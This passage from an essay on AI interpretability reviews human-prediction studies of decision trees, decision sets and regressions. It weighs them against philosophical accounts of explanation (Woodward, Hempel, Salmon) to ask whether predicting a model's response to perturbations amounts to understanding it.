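Slack and colleagues also tested whether the number of operations a model performs predicts how well people do. They rewrote each model's prediction program in plain Python and counted every arithmetic and true-or-false operation as the program ran.

The count can differ between inputs to the same model. In one of their decision trees, the input *a* = −80, *b* = 200 reached an answer after 5 branches and needed 17 operations. The input *a* = −64, *b* = 115 went through 10 branches and needed 32. At each branch, the program looks up a value, checks whether the path has ended and chooses a direction. Their totals fit the formula

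operations = 3 × branches + 2

This agrees with Lipton's point that a model's size and the work needed for one prediction are different things. For the logistic regressions and neural networks, the count was the same for every input.

Slack and colleagues preregistered the hypotheses that people would take longer and be less accurate as the number of operations rose. People did take longer. Their accuracy clearly fell for decision trees, but there was no clear trend for regressions or networks. The researchers suggest that the number of operations may have varied too little among the regressions and networks to show an effect.

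The regressions and networks also did not overlap in their number of operations, so when people predicted regressions better than networks, the reason could have been either the number of operations or the type of model. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which suggested a limit of around 100 operations. But the researchers showed them no other type of model that large, partly because it might have been too large to display, so the limit may apply only to networks.

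The number of operations a computer performs is also a rough measure of how much work a person would have to do. Someone reading a flow chart can see at a glance where a path ends, while a program has to check at every step whether it has reached the end.

### Longer rules and slower answers

Comparing models of a single type avoids confusing the effect of the amount of work with the effect of the model type. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used decision sets, which are lists of separate if-then rules. The rules described which foods fictional aliens liked or which medicines they needed, so participants could not rely on what they knew about real people.

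For both the recipe and the clinical version, the researchers ran three experiments, each varying one kind of complexity:

- The size of the model, with 2, 5 or 10 rules and 2 or 5 terms in each rule's output.
- The number of intermediate concepts, from 1 to 5. Each was a combination of conditions that could recur in several rules.
- The number of times the conditions that applied to an alien appeared in the rules, from 2 to 5.

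They recruited 150 people online for each experiment, 900 in total. They then dropped everyone who failed the practice questions and six people who took more than five minutes on a single question. This left 367, so the results describe people who were already fairly comfortable with logical rules. The table shows how much longer people took to reach a correct answer with each addition.

| Addition | Clinical | Recipe |
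| --- | --- | --- |
| One rule | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One term in each output | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One intermediate concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One repetition of a relevant condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

Going from 1 to 5 intermediate concepts therefore added about 24 seconds, while going from 2 to 10 rules added only 8 or 9. After a correction for multiple tests, the effect of intermediate concepts was significant in both versions, and the effect of repetitions in neither. Rules and output terms had significant effects in only one version. (The paper's text names the recipe version, but its p-values point to the clinical one.)

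None of these additions had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so people took more time on harder questions. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that ten rules were as easy to predict as two. Kim and colleagues' definition includes efficiency, so the extra time would count.

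The form of the rules mattered too. The researchers wrote some intermediate concepts out in full wherever they occurred and gave others a name, which participants had to look up. People were about 8 to 13 seconds slower with the named concepts, although the researchers had expected names to help. The logic was the same either way, so using fewer words did not make the model easier to use.

Participants found it harder to say whether replacing one condition would change whether a recommendation was right than to answer questions about the original inputs. In the experiments on model size, their odds of answering correctly were about a fifth of their odds when stating a recommendation. This may be partly because they had to check the rules twice, which would make it another effect of the number of operations.

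### Different models with the same predictions

The rule sets differed in their recommendations as well as their complexity. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) kept the predictions the same. In their first experiment, 998 people guessed what price a linear regression would predict for apartments in New York. Some had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used eight features. Half of each group could see the weight the model gave each feature.

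The researchers compared the groups on ten apartments for which both models predicted the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Everyone saw the same apartments, with all eight features listed, and had already studied the model's predictions for ten others. Differences between the models in how often or how much their outputs varied therefore could not explain the results.

People made the smallest errors when they could see the weights of the two-feature model. They made the largest errors when they could see the weights of the eight-feature model, and did better with that model when its weights were hidden. The researchers found the same pattern with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to a tenth, although they had registered only the advantage of the visible two-feature model as a hypothesis in advance.

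Complexity seems to have made prediction harder mainly for people who could see the models' weights. The others had to judge from the examples they had studied, and a longer calculation does not make examples harder to learn from if the outputs are the same. A network that takes billions of operations could therefore still be easy to predict. However, the experiment did not test perturbations, and the two models would respond differently to some of them. For example, changing an apartment's maintenance fee could alter the eight-feature model's prediction but not the two-feature model's.

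### Whether to separate them at all

Some researchers would object to removing the effects of simplicity. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues regard interpretability as a property that designers can influence only indirectly, such as through the number of features, and that researchers can measure only indirectly, such as by how well people predict the model. Lage and colleagues similarly wanted to know which kinds of complexity developers should penalise during training. If simplicity is one cause of interpretability, holding it constant removes part of what the researcher wants to measure. Similarly, a study that compared only manuals of the same length couldn't show whether short manuals are easier to learn from.

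Kimura and Tanaka wanted a measure that can also recognise complex models as predictable, which is why they could rank a Fourier series above an ordinary polynomial that looks simpler. If people's scores only followed the number of operations or the rate of change, there would be little reason to test people, because a computer can calculate both. Making a model smaller is also not always an option, because a very simple model may fit the data poorly, as Lage and colleagues point out. They also cite earlier work in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable.

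Which approach is better depends on the decision. Someone choosing between a small model and a large one should compare them as they are, since they will benefit from the small model's simplicity. But if researchers claim that a new training method makes networks easier to understand, they should show that it does more than make them smaller or less responsive.

There is a stronger case for controlling for sensitivity than for the number of operations. Having fewer operations helps people work out what a model will do, and most definitions of interpretability should count that as a benefit. But when a model's output rarely changes, people predict it more accurately even if they have worked out nothing about the model. Knowing that a model is stable is still useful, but it can be stated in one sentence, and the "no change" baseline already fully accounts for it.

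### Matching complexity and sensitivity

People may predict network A better than network B because A's output changes less often or because A needs fewer operations. Matching the networks on one of these properties still leaves the other as a possible explanation. If the networks match on both, the difference must come from something else, such as how they organise their features or how familiar those features are to people.

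Kimura and Tanaka's face network would suit such a comparison. Researchers could train it once with the penalty that pushes mask values towards zero and once without, then put both versions through the same calculations. They would choose photographs and channels so that removing a channel changed half of the answers in each version, and ask people to predict which answers would change. If people did better with the penalised version, that would be good evidence that the penalty makes the network's organisation easier to follow. If they did better with it only before researchers balanced the changes, the penalty probably just made the answers more stable.

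Balancing the perturbations so that half of each network's answers change can introduce new differences between networks. A network that rarely changes its answers may need larger perturbations or unusual inputs to reach that share. With Qwen3-32B as the target model, Mayne and colleagues found that the normalised gain from explanations fell as the original and changed inputs differed in more places. A network that needed larger changes could get a lower score for that reason alone.

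Two models may also change their answers equally often for different reasons, because some language models answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and calculated the best normalised gain possible for a predictor who always knew the most common answer. It was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were almost equal, at 35.6% and 34.9%, so explanations of Qwen3-32B produced a larger share of the possible gain. To separate random changes from those that a perturbation causes, researchers need to run both the original and the perturbed input several times.

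## Whether predicting a network amounts to understanding it

Suppose researchers have controlled for both accuracy and simplicity, and people still predict well how a network responds to changes. To conclude that these people understand the network, the researchers need a further argument:

1. To understand a system is to know what would happen if someone changed it.
2. People who know this predict the effects of changes correctly, and people who don't know it make mistakes.
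3. Correct predictions under perturbation are therefore a measure of understanding.

Kimura and Tanaka do not spell out this argument, and they make the more modest claim that human predictability is "a part of" interpretability. They treat easy prediction as enough to make a model highly interpretable, but not as necessary. For a general criterion, good prediction must be both sufficient and necessary for understanding the network. Kim and colleagues' definition, which requires only correct and efficient prediction, fits the argument better than the one Miller prefers, which requires understanding the cause of a decision.

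### Knowing what would have been different

The first premise closely resembles the philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), C causes E on this account if some possible manipulation of C would change E or its probability solely through its effect on C. Woodward calls such a manipulation an intervention. For a network, the term would cover changes to its inputs as well as changes inside it. Explaining E requires answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" by using a true causal generalisation and the actual conditions to show how E would have differed under other conditions.

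The toy network's "yes" has an explanation of this kind. Its formulas are the generalisation, *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 are the conditions, and together they imply that the answer would have been no if *b* had been 3. The colour of the screen showing the numbers is not part of the explanation, because changing it would not change the answer.

On Woodward's account, some explanations are also deeper than others. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling body after a given time. Newton's law of gravitation also gives the speed for a heavier Earth or a much greater height, so it lets us answer more questions about the same fall and explains it more deeply. Similarly, the toy network's formulas let us answer more questions than the memorised rule about *a* and *b*. Covering more systems does not add depth in this sense. An interpretability method that works on a hundred networks may be more useful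 than one that works on a single network, but that does not mean it explains any of them better.

Philosophers who explain things by their mechanisms would often require more than accurate prediction. A clinical trial can show that a drug makes patients recover without revealing how it works, and many of these philosophers would not accept the result as a description of a mechanism. By their standard, someone who can predict the effect of every changed input knows only the equivalent of many trial results. Tests with interventions inside the network come closer to meeting that standard, though philosophers disagree about how much detail a good explanation should include.

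Even someone who accepts Woodward's account could reject the second premise. On that account, an explanation gives the right answers because they follow from a true generalisation about causes. A test records only the answers, and a person may have reached them in some other way.

### Predicting without understanding

Philosophers of science had a similar dispute in the mid-twentieth century. Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) treated many explanations as arguments that deduce an event from general laws and particular facts, and so show that it was to be expected. The same argument, made before the event, would be a prediction. Hempel defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Inferring understanding from a high prediction score depends on the second claim.

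The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes the best-known counterexample to Hempel's model, which involves a flagpole. With the sun 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. A person can calculate either length from the other using the same laws of light, but the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse.

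A perturbation test can detect the difference between predicting a system and understanding it. If a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow and someone shines a strong lamp on the far half of the shadow, only 5 metres of it remain. Anyone who still inferred the pole's height from its shadow would predict a 5-metre pole. Asking people about other flagpoles in ordinary sunlight would not reveal this mistake, because there the two lengths always vary together. Researchers make the same mistake with a network if they infer a feature's effect from ordinary prompts, where the feature may only accompany the one that causes the effect.

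Hempel gave a medical example of this. Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks, are an early sign of measles, so a doctor who sees them can predict a fever. But the spots do not explain the fever. Hempel suggested that injecting a little of the virus into the cheek might produce the spots without the disease, and a doctor who relied on the spots alone would then wrongly predict a fever.

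Perturbations can also expose irrelevant factors. In an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, John Jones regularly takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Someone who thought the pills were the reason would wrongly expect him to become pregnant if he stopped. Tests that change the supposed cause therefore rule out some of the most damaging counterexamples to Hempel's model, a considerable advantage over tests that only require predictions on new inputs.

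A perturbation test can fail to distinguish understanding from long familiarity. Hempel quotes a dialogue by Galileo in which Sagredo has heard from gunners that a cannon shoots farthest at an elevation of 45 degrees, and says that understanding why this happens far outweighs the mere information. The gunners presumably learned this by changing the elevation, so they would do well in a test that changed it again. A test would need changes they had not practised to distinguish them from Galileo. For example, Galileo deduced that shots at elevations equally far above and below 45 degrees, such as 50 and 40, have the same range, and he thought that perhaps nobody had ever observed this.

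An engineer who has switched off channel 14 of the face network a thousand times is in the gunners' position. Researchers could test whether the engineer can also predict the effects of switching off other channels or making a different kind of change. If so, familiarity with channel 14 can't be the whole reason for the engineer's success. But the gunners did know something about what the range depends on. On Woodward's account they probably had a shallow explanation, and a criterion that comes in degrees can allow for that too.

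It is harder to say that someone who predicts from a memorised table understands the network. If *a* and *b* can each be a whole number from 0 to 10, a table with 121 rows gives the toy network's answer to every input. If each of the three weights can also take ten values, a table with 121,000 rows is enough to predict the effect of every change to an input or a weight without error. Real networks have far more possible cases. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of only 28 by 28 pixels, a number with 237 digits. Fresh test cases therefore exclude the table in practice, but only because nobody could learn or store one that large. The criterion itself does not exclude predicting from a table.

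A person can pass a prediction test by arithmetic alone, even when every case is new. They can fill in the sums on a form, as Slack and colleagues' participants did, and get the right answer without noticing that the input *b* counts against a yes. The same method works after the weights change, because only the numbers on the form are different. Lipton, who equated full understanding with stepping through the whole calculation, would see little wrong with this. But telling someone that the sum comes to 5 is a poor explanation of why the network said yes.

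A time limit would help show whether people have grasped a pattern, because a person who has noticed the role of *b* can say at once that raising it won't produce a yes. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original task would also help, because it asks people to name a change that reverses the answer, and someone who can only run the sums would have to try one change after another. Both measures rely on calculation being slow, so someone who calculates fast enough would still pass without grasping the pattern.

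In response to the flagpole example, some philosophers kept Hempel's idea that an explanation shows what was to be expected and looked for a further condition. Others concluded that he had misunderstood the purpose of explanation. Supporters of human predictability could follow the first group and add a condition, for instance that people also give the reasons for their predictions. That would exclude the table, but researchers would again have to judge the quality of reasons, which a prediction test was supposed to make unnecessary.

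### Understanding without predicting

Hempel's claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction also met objections. The philosopher Michael Scriven described a bridge that collapses from metal fatigue. Investigators can rule out an excessive load and external damage, and find signs of fatigue. But their only evidence that the fatigue was severe enough to bring the bridge down is that it fell, so they could not have predicted the collapse. Hempel replied that his claim was conditional, and that the investigators could have predicted the collapse if they had known beforehand how severe the fatigue was.

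People often understand a network's mistake in the same way, after the fact. Few people would have expected Gemma to misread a function because its values were named "max" and "min", but the mistake made sense once researchers found the cause. Hempel's reply suggests a fairer test, in which people first learn the explanation and then predict what happens when someone names another function's values "max" and "min".

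Prediction can also fail because of chance. Many language models select each word at random, with some words more probable than others, so even someone who knew every probability could not be sure which word would come next. On one of Salmon's accounts, people who know the relevant factors and the probabilities understand an unlikely outcome of a random process just as well as a likely one. A test can allow for this by asking people to predict how a perturbation changes the probability of a word.

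In a chaotic system, nothing is random and a person may know the whole mechanism. Take the rule

new *x* = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

and apply it 20 times. Starting from 0.3, the result is about 0.942. Starting from 0.300001, it is about 0.033. The rule fits on one line, yet nobody could predict the effect of that tiny change without working through the steps. A person can still understand why. Small differences roughly double at each step on average, and 20 doublings multiply a difference by about a million. The same person can also predict correctly that the result will stay between 0 and 1. Their understanding shows in some predictions and not in others, so a test that asked only for the final number would miss it.

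Image networks can be similarly sensitive. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* mentions convolutional networks that misclassified images after changes too small for people to see. Someone comparing two photographs that look identical has no visible reason to predict different answers, however much they know about the network.

A model can also be too large for people to predict, even without any such sensitivity. A weighted sum of 1,000 inputs has a very simple mechanism, but hardly anyone could calculate it in their head. This counts against Lipton's standard, and he accepted that linear models with very many inputs are not intrinsically interpretable. It counts less against Kimura and Tanaka's definition, because people can read the effect of changing one input from its weight, without knowing the total. This shortcut doesn't work for a large neural network, because the slope of its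 output changes at too many points.

### Prediction with tools

A natural reply is to let people use tools. Astronomers use computers to calculate eclipses, and nobody concludes that they don't understand the orbits of the Earth and the Moon. Someone who knows the chaotic rule can use a calculator to predict the result for 0.300001 in a minute. If understanding means having the right information, people should not have to do the arithmetic in their heads to count as understanding.

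But if people may use any tool, they can run the network itself and predict its response to any perturbation by making the change and reading the result, even if they know nothing about the network. Every network would then be predictable apart from random variation, so the criterion would no longer distinguish between them. Allowing any tool would also drop the requirement of "easiness" from Kimura and Tanaka's definition.

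A compromise would allow some tools and forbid running the target model or a copy of it. The boundary is hard to draw because some tools, such as Guo and colleagues' attributions, require a pass through the network. A limit on computing time, say 1% of what the network needs, would be easier to enforce. The score would then depend on the person and the tool together, and a better tool could raise it even if the person learned nothing.

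Philosophers have raised a related worry about Woodward's account. If a better explanation is one that answers more questions about possible changes, the most detailed description may always be the best explanation, although Woodward has disputed this. For a network, that description would be the complete list of weights, which determines how the network responds to any change but which hardly anyone could use. If people are tested without tools, the list no longer counts as an ideal explanation, but anything too large to work out mentally then counts as something people don't understand.

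### Changes that the test leaves out

A person's prediction score also depends on which perturbations the researchers chose. For instance, someone might expect the toy network's score to drop by 3 whenever *b* rises by 1. If *a* is 2, they will be right every time as long as the test keeps *b* between 1 and 4, but wrong beyond that range.

Ordinary physical laws have the same limitation. Hooke's law, which relates a spring's force to how far it is stretched, holds for moderate stretching and fails when the spring breaks. On Woodward's account, it still explains the spring's behaviour within its range. A defender of human predictability can also attach a range to every score, saying, for example, that people can predict how a particular network responds to replacing one word in a film review. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about extreme perturbations, as long as people always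 quote the score with its range.

Rare perturbations are a more serious problem because they can lie inside the range. Suppose one edit in 10,000 makes a network behave dangerously. A test with 200 randomly chosen edits has only a 2% chance of including such an edit. Even if it does, a person who fails to foresee the danger loses only half a percentage point on the test.

Outside the laboratory, changes to a model's inputs may be far from random. Lipton notes that people can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which lowers their debt ratio. Once many applicants do this, the changes that matter are those applicants find useful, and a sample of earlier applications may contain few of them.

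Researchers can search for perturbations whose effects people predict wrongly, and report the worst results alongside the average. But a hard enough search will probably find failures for any large network. If a single failure meant that people did not understand a network, nobody would understand any large network. Researchers therefore have to judge which failures matter, and that depends on what people want to use the network for.

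### Useful explanations that are not faithful

An explanation may also help people predict a model without describing how the model works. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish how plausible an explanation seems to people from how faithful it is, meaning how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They imagine a system that explains a language-processing model's answers by highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People distrust the answers explained with punctuation, so they become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the highlighted text had no special importance to the model.

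People in this example judge whether an answer is correct, not what the model will do, but the trick is easy to adapt to prediction. A system could highlight content words whenever an answer is hard to change, and punctuation whenever almost any edit would reverse it. People who learned this pattern would predict changes better, even though the highlighting would not show them which words mattered.

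This highlighting is informative because it reveals how stable each answer is, but it is meant to show which words mattered. Researchers could separate the two by asking about a pair of edits to each text, one that changes the answer and one that does not. Knowing which words mattered would help people tell the edits apart, while knowing how stable the answer is would not.

Some unfaithful explanations predict the correct output for every input. A program can add the whole numbers from 1 to 10 one at a time, or multiply 10 by 11 and halve the result. Both methods give 55, and they agree for every other upper limit too. Someone who thought the program multiplied, when it really added, would still predict all its outputs correctly. An intervention that made the program skip the 7 would reveal the error, because the program would return 48 and the multiplication method has no step that corresponds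 to adding 7.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, who do not necessarily endorse the idea, many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. They include forward simulation among these tests. The assumption is doubtful when a test changes only inputs, because two different methods of addition can give the same sums. An explanation is counted as unfaithful if it leads to different outputs from the model's. Such tests are therefore better at exposing bad explanations than at confirming good ones. Even a failure is ambiguous when a person makes the predictions, because they may have misread an accurate explanation.

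Whether an explanation's unfaithfulness matters depends on its use. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst possible outcome, because the explanation has legal consequences. Someone who only wants to know when a translation program will fail can accept a less faithful explanation. An explanation's usefulness, unlike its faithfulness, also depends on the reader. Karvonen and colleagues' trained reports, for example, helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

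Jacovi and Goldberg argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation loses information because it simplifies the model's reasoning, so critics can nearly always find an input for which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or group of inputs. Prediction tests are partly compatible with this approach, since an explanation that predicts correctly under many kinds of intervention has fewer remaining ways to be wrong.

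### Prediction as one goal among several

Some of the disagreement comes from treating interpretability as a single thing. Lipton argued that it covers several distinct ideas, and collected five aims that researchers had given for it:

- Trust, which may mean confidence that a model performs well, or comfort with leaving decisions to it.
- Causality, where researchers hope that a model's associations will suggest causes in the world, as with smoking and lung cancer.
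- Transferability, or whether a model will still work when conditions change.
- Informativeness, where a model helps a person decide, for instance by showing a doctor similar cases.
- Fair and ethical decisions, such as not discriminating by race.

Developers also use interpretability methods to find faults, improve performance and establish that a model has some property on every input. These goals need different things from a method. For example, a short proof shows that the toy network's score can never fall below −4 when only its inputs change, but it doesn't help anyone predict a particular score. Another use is to persuade an auditor or a customer that a model is sound, and an attractive but misleading picture may do that as well as an accurate one.

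Lipton's example of a model for pneumonia patients shows that someone can predict a model's output without understanding the reason for it. The model estimated the probability of death and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. A doctor who learned this could correctly predict how adding asthma to a patient's record would change the estimate. But the pattern probably arose because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide who needs urgent care, those patients might lose the treatment that had kept their risk low.

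The doctor's predictions about the model would be perfect but would not reveal this danger. Changing the inputs, activations or weights of the trained model shows how it responds, but not why it learned to respond that way. Finding that out would require studying the training data, or retraining the model on data in which everyone received the same treatment. Kimura and Tanaka's definition does not cover changes to the training data, although Woodward's account of explanation easily could.

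There is still a good reason to give prediction a special place among these goals, because people can feel that they understand a model when they don't, as participants' ratings of explanations suggest, and a failed prediction can show that they don't. Many of the other goals also depend on prediction. An engineer who repairs a fault has to predict what the repair will do, and a hospital that wants to use the pneumonia model safely has to predict what will happen to patients with asthma once doctors follow its advice. The hospital's prediction is about the hospital as well as the model, so no test of the model alone could have measured it.
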